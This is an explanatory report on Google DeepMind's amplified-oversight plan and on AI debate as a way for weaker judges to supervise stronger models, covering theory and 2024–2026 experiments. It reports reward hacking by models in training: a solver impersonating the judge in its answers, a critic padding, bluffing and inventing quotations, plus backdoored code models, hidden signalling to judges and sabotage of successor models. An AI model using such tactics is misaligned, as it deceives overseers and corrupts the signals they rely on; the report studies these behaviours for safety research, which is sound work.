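# Google DeepMind's amplified-oversight agenda and its view on whether alignment will scale

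## Google DeepMind's plan for aligning AI that exceeds its overseers

Amplified oversight is Google DeepMind's term for using AI to help an overseer judge work that the overseer could not judge alone. It is the first step in the AI laboratory's plan for alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

Amplified oversight is needed because of how developers train AI systems. A model produces an answer, an overseer (a person, or another model standing in for one) scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common version of this process, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. This teaches the model to produce what the overseer approves of, which is good work as long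 as the overseer can tell good work from bad. Otherwise, a confident wrong answer may score as high as a right one, and training makes the model more likely to give such answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets reward by exploiting scoring errors without doing the intended task.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo's most famous move, Move 37, had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) recalls that even Go experts did not see at first how good it was. An expert scoring AlphaGo move by move might have marked it as a blunder and trained the program never to play it again. In Go, the result of the game can correct such a mistake,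 but a legal contract or a research plan has no comparable final score.

### The April 2025 paper and its assumptions

Shah and colleagues published their plan in April 2025. The paper has thirty authors, including Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still called it the best place to read their team's overall vision. The plan concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), specifically a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Such a system would outperform almost anyone who had to check its work, but it would still fall well short of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything.

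Google DeepMind's plan covers only harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, and concentrates on two causes, people misusing AI and misalignment. It defines misalignment more narrowly than many researchers do, as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. Dragan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is asked to get cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to take seats that other people already hold. The plan uses "knowingly" broadly, to include any case where the harm could in principle be predicted from factors in the system or its training, even if the system could never put those factors into words. If an AI jokes about death to a user without knowing that the user is at a funeral, the plan classes that as a mistake rather than misalignment.

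Four assumptions about the future of AI shape the plan. One is that AI capabilities are not capped at human level. Shah and colleagues looked for a principled argument that progress must stop at the level of the best humans and found none. In chess, the best program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, well above the human record of 2882. If the same happens across many tasks, the gap between AI and its overseers will widen and oversight will get harder. The plan therefore does not rely on human overseers alone for sufficiently powerful systems.

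Google DeepMind is very unsure when powerful AI will arrive but considers 2030 plausible. It therefore wants an "anytime" plan, one that a developer could put into practice quickly by adding to existing training methods. The plan leaves out slower research, such as applying formal mathematical methods to AI, although Google DeepMind thinks this work is worth funding and might give stronger guarantees.

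They also take seriously the possibility of acceleration, in which AI automates AI research and so speeds up its own improvement. There is a simple economic model behind this. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power c, and let A stand for the efficiency of the software. Then A grows at the rate

dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β + 1)

where θ is a constant, λ measures how well extra research effort pays, and β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. If λ/β is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with every improvement. Below 1, it falls. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. In other fields of software the median estimates lie above 1, though not by a statistically significant margin. The model also ignores the computing power that experiments need, which would slow the loop, and any growth in the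 stock of computing power, which would speed it up. "Plausible" is about as much as this evidence supports, and it is the word the authors use.

People might therefore have very little calendar time to notice a safety problem and react, so AI would have to take on a growing share of the safety work. In November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. That is the beginning of the loop, but it doesn't show whether the ratio is above or below 1.

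The remaining assumption, approximate continuity, is that general capabilities will not jump sharply when inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. This limits what the plan must handle. Progress may still be very fast in calendar time if the inputs are growing fast. The plan can also tolerate some surprises, provided they are rare, moderate in size and confined to narrow skills. If the assumption holds, developers can test the plan on each generation of models and find its faulty assumptions before the next generation depends on them.

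In the body of the paper, Shah and colleagues add a fifth assumption, that developers will keep building AI through large-scale learning and search. Oversight comes first in the plan because learning requires a signal that separates good actions from bad. They write that if another way of building AI took over, they would have to rethink the approach from scratch.

### The standard for amplified oversight

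Google DeepMind wants the feedback on each AI output to be as good as a human overseer could give if that person understood all the AI's reasons for producing it and had unlimited ability to reflect on the right decision.

The bar follows from Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment, under which a misaligned output comes from something in the system that its designers would not endorse. An overseer who knew everything the system "knew", and who never endorsed anything wrongly, would catch every such output. Harm that the AI could not have foreseen would still get through. For example, if an AI designs a new compound and neither it nor anyone else suspects that the compound is destructive, perfect knowledge of the AI's reasons would not reveal the danger.

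No actual person meets this standard, even on easy questions. Raters get tired, tend to favor answers that agree with their own views, and may favor long answers too. Some of the AI's reasons may also have no short explanation. A model can pick up a statistical pattern from an enormous amount of data and act on it correctly, yet have no argument to offer for it. Shah and colleagues say that oversight should still take such reasons into account, but they list this as a difficulty and don't offer a solution. And because the ideal overseer does not exist, nobody can compare a real signal with the ideal one in the cases that matter most.

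DeepMind proposes having AI search for flaws so that the overseer has a smaller question to answer. For example, even expert lawyers would need a very long time to establish that a contract of several thousand pages does what the client wanted. If an AI points to a possible flaw in a few particular lines, a person can read those lines and quickly decide whether the flaw is real. In debate, the main version of the idea, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's work to a judge. The method reduces a hard question to easier ones, which DeepMind hypothesizes people can answer. If people have systematic biases on the easier questions too, DeepMind suggests modeling the bias and correcting for it.

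Most researchers outside the company call this field scalable oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for instance, lists debate under that heading and warns that such techniques might not scale to superhuman systems. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) explain in *Human-AI Complementarity* that the Google DeepMind team chose "amplified" instead because "scalable" can also refer to checking a very large number of outputs.

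Jain and colleagues also tested how well people and AI oversee together on a task that is already hard for people, judging whether a sentence written by Gemini, Google's AI model, is factually accurate. On 1,918 sentences, an AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, and human raters recruited online were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of several people raised the human figure to 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing them search results and quotations that the AI had gathered raised it to 91.3%.

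Raters did no better when they also saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, because they relied on the AI too heavily. As they gained practice, even the evidence alone stopped helping. The experiment gives some support to the idea that AI can strengthen a human overseer who is already weaker than the AI. But it used questions whose answers careful human checkers could establish, since the researchers needed those answers to score everyone. A system as capable as the 2025 paper describes would often produce work that has no such answer key.

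### From a good signal to an aligned model

Even an excellent oversight signal is hard to train on, mostly because of the resources needed to produce it. Amplified oversight takes several rounds of AI work and perhaps a person's attention for each output, and a developer has a limited supply of both. Shah and colleagues expect to reduce this burden with models that take fewer resources to run, learn to approximate the signal, and pass a case to a stronger overseer when they are unsure. The researchers also want more information from each judgment. A verdict that one answer beats another conveys at most one bit, however long the overseer thought about it, whereas written criticism or a score for every step identifies exactly what went wrong.

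A model can perform perfectly throughout this training and still learn the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralization, a model learns a goal that fits everything it met in training but differs from the intended one and leads to bad behavior in new situations. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that writes software and receives a reward each time its programmers deploy one of its proposed changes. The programmers want it to learn to write good code, but it learns to get its changes deployed. In this example the reviewers also miss some subtle faults, but the problem would remain even if they accepted only good code. Both goals would then produce the same behavior and earn the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not steer the model toward the intended one. The difference would show later, when the developers trusted the system and gave it more permissions. It could then slip in a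 vulnerability that let it deploy code without review.

For this reason Google DeepMind directs amplified oversight only at flawed rewards and leaves goal misgeneralization to the last step, robust training. In this step the developer looks for situations in which the model would behave badly, adds them to training, and applies the oversight signal there too. The developer can use automated methods to search for inputs that make the model fail, and can use estimates of the model's uncertainty to identify where another example would teach it most.

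The search for inputs that trigger bad behavior may miss some of them. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained coding models to insert security holes only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training afterwards did not remove the behavior. The experimenters planted that trigger on purpose, so the result is weak evidence of how often triggers arise by themselves, but it does show that a model can keep one through further training. A deceptive model might even pick a trigger that its developers cannot produce, such as the factors of a very large number, which are easy to recognize but extremely hard to find. One proposed answer is to alter the model's internal activations directly, as if it had seen the factors, and then train on how it behaves. Shah and colleagues also warn that when bad behavior disappears in training, the model may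 simply have learned to hide it, and they advise checking the finished model with methods that were not used in its training.

In case all of this fails, the plan has a second line of defense, which uses monitoring and computer security to limit the harm a misaligned model can do.

### The limits that the authors set

Shah and colleagues plan for capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several scales of AI development. They do not require their methods to work for arbitrarily capable AI, and they justify this by appealing to approximate continuity. If capabilities arrive gradually, there should be time to see the next problem coming. Shah describes the team's planning horizon as "somewhere between three months and five years", depending on the work (quoted in the LessWrong post *rohin shah on agi safety*).

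Google DeepMind's plan defers the risk of goal drift, in which a model learns or reasons so powerfully after training that its concepts and therefore its goals change. In April 2025, Google DeepMind thought models were far too weak at this sort of learning for the risk to be pressing, and it urged developers to keep measuring this ability. That judgment applied to the models of the time and is now twenty months old. On self-improvement, the plan covers AI that does research much as human researchers do, but leaves for later AI that edits its own weights, the numbers that training sets.

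Google DeepMind also puts off dealing with the novel risks of superintelligence, arguing that nobody yet knows which capabilities would create them. It argues that overseers have enough advantages to supervise AI that is moderately more capable than they are, even if the same methods would not work on a superintelligence. Beyond that stage, it hopes for bootstrapping, in which each aligned generation of AI helps to align the next better than people could. Bootstrapping can only start from a model that training has successfully aligned. A misaligned model restrained only by security measures has no reason to do its best work on its successor, and might sabotage it.

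Google DeepMind's researchers call their plan a research agenda with many open problems, and they consider governance, which they do not cover, at least as important as the technical work. Amplified oversight remains a research aim. Shah and Farquhar wrote in 2026 that it is meant to help weak overseers give strong AI systems good incentives during training, which would "ideally" let the team align superhuman AI. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using oversight protocols of this kind in production.

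## How debate could let a weaker judge supervise a stronger AI

The idea of debate between AI systems predates Google DeepMind's plan by seven years. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* while all three worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving later moved to Google DeepMind, where by November 2023 he was publishing theoretical work on debate with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras. He has since left, first for the UK government's AI Security Institute, but he still writes papers on debate with Brown-Cohen and Piliouras.

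### The game

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one debater's win is the other's loss. A developer repeats this many times, usually with copies of one model on both sides, and trains the model on the verdicts. After training, the developer can ask the model for an answer without running a debate.

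Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The dispute now depends on how long a passport takes, which the judge can look up without learning more about either place.

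This exchange leaves out nearly everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches, prices and the season. It can do so because a debater who drops a line of argument concedes it. If Alice had answered Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii!", she would have lost, because Bali had already beaten Alaska. Each side therefore has to lead with its best point, so a single line of argument between strong debaters is evidence about all the lines they didn't pursue. Similarly, an amateur can watch two Go professionals play one game and learn something about which is better, even without understanding the moves.

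### What a judge could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues modeled the judge as a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can settle only questions in the class called P. If one AI presents a proof x, which may be extremely hard to find but is easy to check, the judge can settle questions in the larger class NP. For these questions, the answer to question q is yes exactly when some x makes H(q, x) true.

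With a second AI, the judge can test claims of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true". Alice chooses x, and Bob looks for a y that breaks her claim. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can, with optimal play, decide any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needed exponential time. Complexity theorists generally believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

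A small version of one of the 2018 examples shows where this power comes from. Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers up to 16, when there are six. She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and she says four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Her figures must add up to seven, so at least one is false, and Bob points to the second. She splits that range too, claiming one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob points to the second range again. Two more splits leave Alice claiming that 15 is prime, which the judge can disprove by dividing by three. For a range of a million numbers, Alice and Bob would need about twenty splits.

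The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge never gets the final check wrong. For real debates, Irving and colleagues' hopes depended on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they said that only experiments could show where this holds. If it fails on some kind of question, training will teach the models to lie about it. Training must also settle near the best strategies and stay there. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then one starts lying again and wins.

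"AI safety via debate" reports one experiment, which used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each digit. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% of the time from four. Two debaters that saw the whole image then took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. When the liar had to commit to its false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four, but the judge had to compare only two digits. When any wrong guess among the ten digits counted as a win for the liar, which is closer to the original task, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The debaters were search programs that could consult the judge directly. They could choose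 misleading pixels but could not fake them, so the experiment tested selective evidence but not false statements.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates, some about physics problems, in which people played all the roles. The dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers blocked most of them by changing the rules. For example, they countered ambiguity with cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent saved earlier in the debate, which doesn't know how the argument has gone since then. They had no fix for the obfuscated argument, a false argument split into so many hard steps that no one can find the faulty one.

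Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a 100-step argument in which one step is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob knows the conclusion is wrong because he reached the right answer by another route, but to win he must name the false step, and he can only guess. In 99 debates out of 100, the judge checks the step he names and finds it true, so Alice wins and training rewards her for the false answer.

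The judge could instead side with Bob whenever he says there is a flaw somewhere, but then Bob could defeat a sound 100-step argument by saying the same thing. The two cases look almost identical to the judge, because every step in the sound argument is true and 99% of the steps in the unsound one are. Checking all 100 steps would distinguish them, but then the debate would save no work, and a serious argument might have millions of steps.

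Number theory provides a real example. A quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. Alice can still claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and say that no range contains one. Both debaters know that she is wrong, but Bob would have to factor the number to show which range contains a factor, and that may be practically impossible. Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick. The physics arguments worried them more, because they looked like honest ones. To make such an argument, a debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway, then argues from it and repeats the process. The debater doesn't need to know where the error is.

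Obfuscation undoes much of the PSPACE result, which relied on debaters powerful enough to find any flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the debaters have only polynomial computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, roughly NP with some randomness allowed. They wanted debate to favor the correct answer whenever the model could efficiently find it. Obfuscation makes that aim, and Google DeepMind's similar standard, harder to meet because a model may find a correct answer that it cannot prove to a layperson step by step.

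### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument, with every step broken down until a person could check it. Bob can then go through all the steps, using what he has learned about how people judge them, and point to the false one. The judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the task, so a rater could supervise the drafting of a long contract by reading a small, fixed number of sentences.

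The number of samples a judge needs can be large even when it is fixed. When human answers to the same question vary, the judge has to ask it many times to estimate a probability. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the formula for the number of samples as 192 × d² × log 100, where d is 150 times a measure of how sharply the final answer responds to small changes in those probabilities. If that measure is 1, settling one disputed step takes millions of samples. Constants in proofs like this are usually much larger than practice requires, but the theorem alone does not guarantee that a judge will need few samples.

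Brown-Cohen and colleagues used two debaters because the classic theorems about checking a single prover do not hold for computations that rely on a black box such as human judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends efficient single-prover protocols to such computations, so the second debater may not always be necessary.

Writing out the argument is the greater burden, because a model that proposes a change to a large program would have to document why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument that is short when the AI can rely on its own judgment may be far too long to write down when a person must be able to check every step. The debaters then have to expand only the part in dispute, as they did with the prime numbers, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

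### Putting probabilities on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps that selective expansion but gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim to expand and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low or too high. If she is right, she gains in proportion to his error, and otherwise she loses. In the last round, the judge checks one step directly.

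In the 100-step case, Alice first presents ten blocks of ten steps. Bob is sure that one block contains an error but has no idea which, so he gives each block a 90% chance of being sound. Alice picks a block and lists its ten steps, and Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being true. This fits his earlier figure, since ten steps with a 1% chance each of being the false one make a 10% chance for the block. If Alice now bets that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 when the judge finds the step true and loses 0.99 when it is false. Her average gain is

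0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Betting the other way also gains her nothing on average, unless she knows something about where the error is. Bob also gave her overall conclusion a probability near zero at the start, so she gains nothing by asserting it, and obfuscation no longer helps her.

The bets penalize Bob too little when Alice is honest and he lies. Suppose all 100 steps are true and Bob gives exactly the same probabilities. Alice bets that 99% is too low and wins every time, but she wins only 0.01, even though Bob has rejected a true conclusion. The protocol compensates by raising the stakes in later rounds, and how well this works depends on what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. An argument is ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim can make the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. In a block of ten steps that must all be true,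 a 10% doubt about each step can be enough to make the whole block fail, so ρ is 10.

Training needs on the order of ρ^d debates before the rewards distinguish honest answers from dishonest ones, where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 10 and two levels, that is about 100 debates, which is no better than checking steps at random. The protocol therefore saves no work when every step in a chain of reasoning must be correct.

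It does much better when the evidence is redundant. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a critic must overturn a quarter of those favorable studies to remove the majority, so ρ is only 4 however many studies there are. For brittle arguments such as mathematical proofs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the debaters supply proofs that a computer can check. When Alice has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it even if it is sound, which makes the protocol less useful but doesn't let a false claim through. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* also objects that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. If all the favorable studies relied on the same faulty lab test, a judge who examined one of them might find nothing wrong.

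The theorem also requires that an honest Alice be able to answer every subclaim in her own argument. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that grows in the proof as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. For ten subclaims this is about a billion, so in practice each level would have to be limited to a few. The proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing that strategy requires the true answers, so developers can't run it and would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three new co-authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found and fixed the error, and this section uses the corrected condition from the July 2026 version.

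### The judge's workload and the judge's mistakes

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. In their protocol, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads which operation Bob named, Alice's result for it and its two inputs. For a computation of s operations, this takes at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million operations. By the same method, a judge can decide any PSPACE question while reading a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the question's length. This is good evidence that human reading time need not be the bottleneck. However, the theorem again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it does not address obfuscated arguments, and the paper lists the case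 of limited debaters as an open problem.

Even a judge who always reaches the right verdict may come away from the debate with other impressions. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can often win with any of several true arguments, and can choose among them for reasons unrelated to the question. In a debate about whether a contract is valid, for example, it might pick the true points that also make one supplier look unreliable. Holland and colleagues worked out a narrower case mathematically. In the 2023 protocol for variable human answers, the judge tolerates small errors in Alice's probabilities, so she can adjust them slightly up or down to signal a hidden fact without hurting her chance of winning. The amount she reveals can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The researchers measured how much information gets through but did not test whether it misleads anyone. Their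 partial remedy is to check for small errors that persist over several rounds.

Systematic mistakes by the judge are a more direct threat, because they corrupt the reward. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to assume to argue from debate that a system is safe. Irving (2025) identifies systematic human error as a weak point of that argument in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argues that debaters can steer toward a judge's blind spots, and proposes juries as a partial remedy. Juries help when the jurors make different mistakes. If eleven jurors are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 75% of the time. But if a shared bias leaves each juror with a 40% chance of being right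 on some question, the majority is right about 25% of the time, so a debater with a false case would want to move the debate to such questions.

Debate can sometimes correct a judge's existing beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), about half of the human judges started with mistaken general beliefs about the topic. After a debate, their accuracy in choosing between two statements rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Judges who heard a single AI adviser did not improve.

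Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how far rhetoric can sway a judge. They had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether or not it was right (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2). No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the result overstates the effect of a random rewrite, but training would similarly select for whatever works on the judge. Google DeepMind proposes correcting for such biases. A developer would first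 have to measure them, which Liu and colleagues could do because every story had a known culprit.

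## What experiments with debate have found

Until recently, most experiments used models that had not been trained to debate. Debate tended to help when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, since they could quote the relevant passages. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and other Google DeepMind researchers also tried tasks where the debaters had no hidden information, and the effects were weak or absent, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) showed that training the debaters could make the judge more accurate. But the experimenters told those debaters which answer to defend, and it was wrong half the time. Google DeepMind's plan depends instead on whether debate training improves a model's own answers.

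### Training with and without a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) tested this by training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge stayed the same throughout and got about 66% of the problems right when it tried to solve them itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the experiment a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

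The baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The model, playing Alice, wrote a solution, and its reward was an AI judge's verdict on whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who wrote a critique of Alice's solution for the judge to read. The researchers sampled the judge's verdict eight times, so if six verdicts favored Alice, she got a reward of 0.75 and Bob got 0.25.

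A developer would discard Bob after training, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton note in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Neither version used the true answers as a reward. The researchers used them only to measure accuracy and in a third version, which rewarded Alice whenever her answer was correct and gave a rough upper limit.

On problems that the model had not trained on, accuracy peaked at 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the true answers as the reward. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the other two:

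(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

This percentage is sensitive to small changes in the scores because the whole gap is less than five points. If debate had peaked one point lower, the percentage would have been 24%. The researchers ran the baseline three times, debate four times and the true-answer version once. They calculated a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they note that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

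The two methods differed more after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. With debate, her accuracy stayed close to its peak. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy peaks, so they cannot stop training there. Comparing only the peaks therefore makes the baseline look better than it would be in practice.

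In the baseline, without debate, Alice learned to manipulate the judge by inserting comments into her solutions that impersonated the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. She also wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With debate, Alice still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed, but she did not develop the other habits.

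Tricks like these seem to transfer to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the model trained on true answers did much worse on unseen problems, while the models trained on the judge's verdicts lost less of their reward. A likely reason is that the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, even a few hackable tasks in a large training set could do a lot of damage.

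The researchers don't know exactly why debate protects the judge. They tried simpler remedies, but asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking, and making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and then led to worse hacking. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not train alongside Alice was no better than no critic.

### The critic's own hacking

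Bob also hacked the judge. In early runs, his critiques grew longer because the judge tended to accept long ones. He soon won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers stopped this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and penalizing Bob for going over. They now think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless the developer restricts the players. A word limit is a crude restriction, since a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

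Even within the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. In most runs he was instructed to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded, because he received more reward when Alice lost.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are partly comfortable with this. They compare Bob to a defense attorney who argues for his side regardless of the facts, and they accept that he may lie, since only Alice's answer is kept. This works as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If Bob is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 30% of Alice's correct answers and 10% of her wrong ones, she still does better by being right. But if Bob can get the judge to reject everything, her reward no longer depends on her answer, and she learns nothing useful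 from training.

Another experiment suggests that Bob could often tell whether a solution was right but couldn't convince the judge. The researchers froze Alice and trained Bob with the true answers. He became reasonably accurate when they rewarded him for classifying her solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from.

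Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than fifty words. The baseline model hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critique helped, and letting Alice write a rebuttal helped more, bringing her accuracy almost to the level that debate reached with the normal judge. With the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference. The extra round improved the reward, but the arguments were poor and neither debater became honest. Bob bluffed by inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the question, and Alice replied with capital letters and accusations.

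Finally, the researchers told Alice in her prompt to give wrong answers. At first she mostly obeyed, and sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later in training she ignored the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the usual level. The same happened without Bob, so the reward was mainly responsible, though debate again kept the judge reliable for longer. When the researchers told Bob to mislead a weakened judge, he kept inventing errors until the end of training, but Alice's answers still improved.

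This is a mild test of misalignment. Following an instruction to answer wrongly lowers Alice's reward from the start, so training can begin removing that behavior immediately. Goal misgeneralization, where the wrong goal earns full reward, would be a harder test. Kenton and colleagues leave it to later work to study misalignment that a model has learned rather than been prompted to show.

### Why mathematics may flatter debate

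A mathematics problem has one right answer, and a judge can often check a disputed step by doing the calculation. The judge in this experiment could solve about two thirds of the problems without help. Google DeepMind mainly wants debate for "fuzzy" tasks, such as open-ended research or judging whether code will be easy to maintain. On those tasks, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

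The answer key also helped the researchers design the experiment. They could see Alice's accuracy collapse when Bob's critiques grew too long, and check that a word limit fixed it. On a fuzzy task they would have seen only that Bob was winning most debates, which could equally mean that Alice's work was bad. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful model as a stand-in for the truth in such experiments. That would allow further tests, but only on questions that the more powerful model answers reliably.

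The task was harder than it needed to be because the judge had to rule on Alice's final answer, not her reasoning. A faulty argument can still reach the right number, so finding a mistake did not settle the debate. The judge might still have to solve the whole problem, which debate is meant to make unnecessary.

Alice also took longer to reach her peak with debate, because the researchers had to use a learning rate four times lower to keep training stable and only half of each batch went toward improving her solutions.

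### How other experiments compare

Three other experiments from 2026 appear to reach different conclusions, partly because they tested different things. Wells and colleagues trained both debaters, as Google DeepMind did, and measured whether the first debater's answers improved. Elasky and colleagues did no training and measured whether a critique helped a judge label existing answers as right or wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also used untrained debaters, assigned each a side, and measured how far people and AI models changed their minds. Untrained debaters have had no chance to learn a particular judge's weaknesses, so only experiments with training can show how bad judge hacking becomes.

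The experiment by Wells and colleagues is the closest to Google DeepMind's. They too used mathematics problems, a weaker AI judge, and a baseline without a critic. The answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse during training. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the task. The model that Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of their problems, and they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text), apparently to leave it something to learn. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing one element at a time. Both teams found that critics drift toward reward hacking and that the solver can improve anyway.

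Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming problems and abstract visual puzzles. Their critics could agree or disagree with the proposed answer. For comparison, the model that had produced the answer defended it without opposition. Debate improved the judge's score, which gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and had no significant effect in the other two. The gain was 14 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the debater and Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, but only 1.4 points with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B in those roles.

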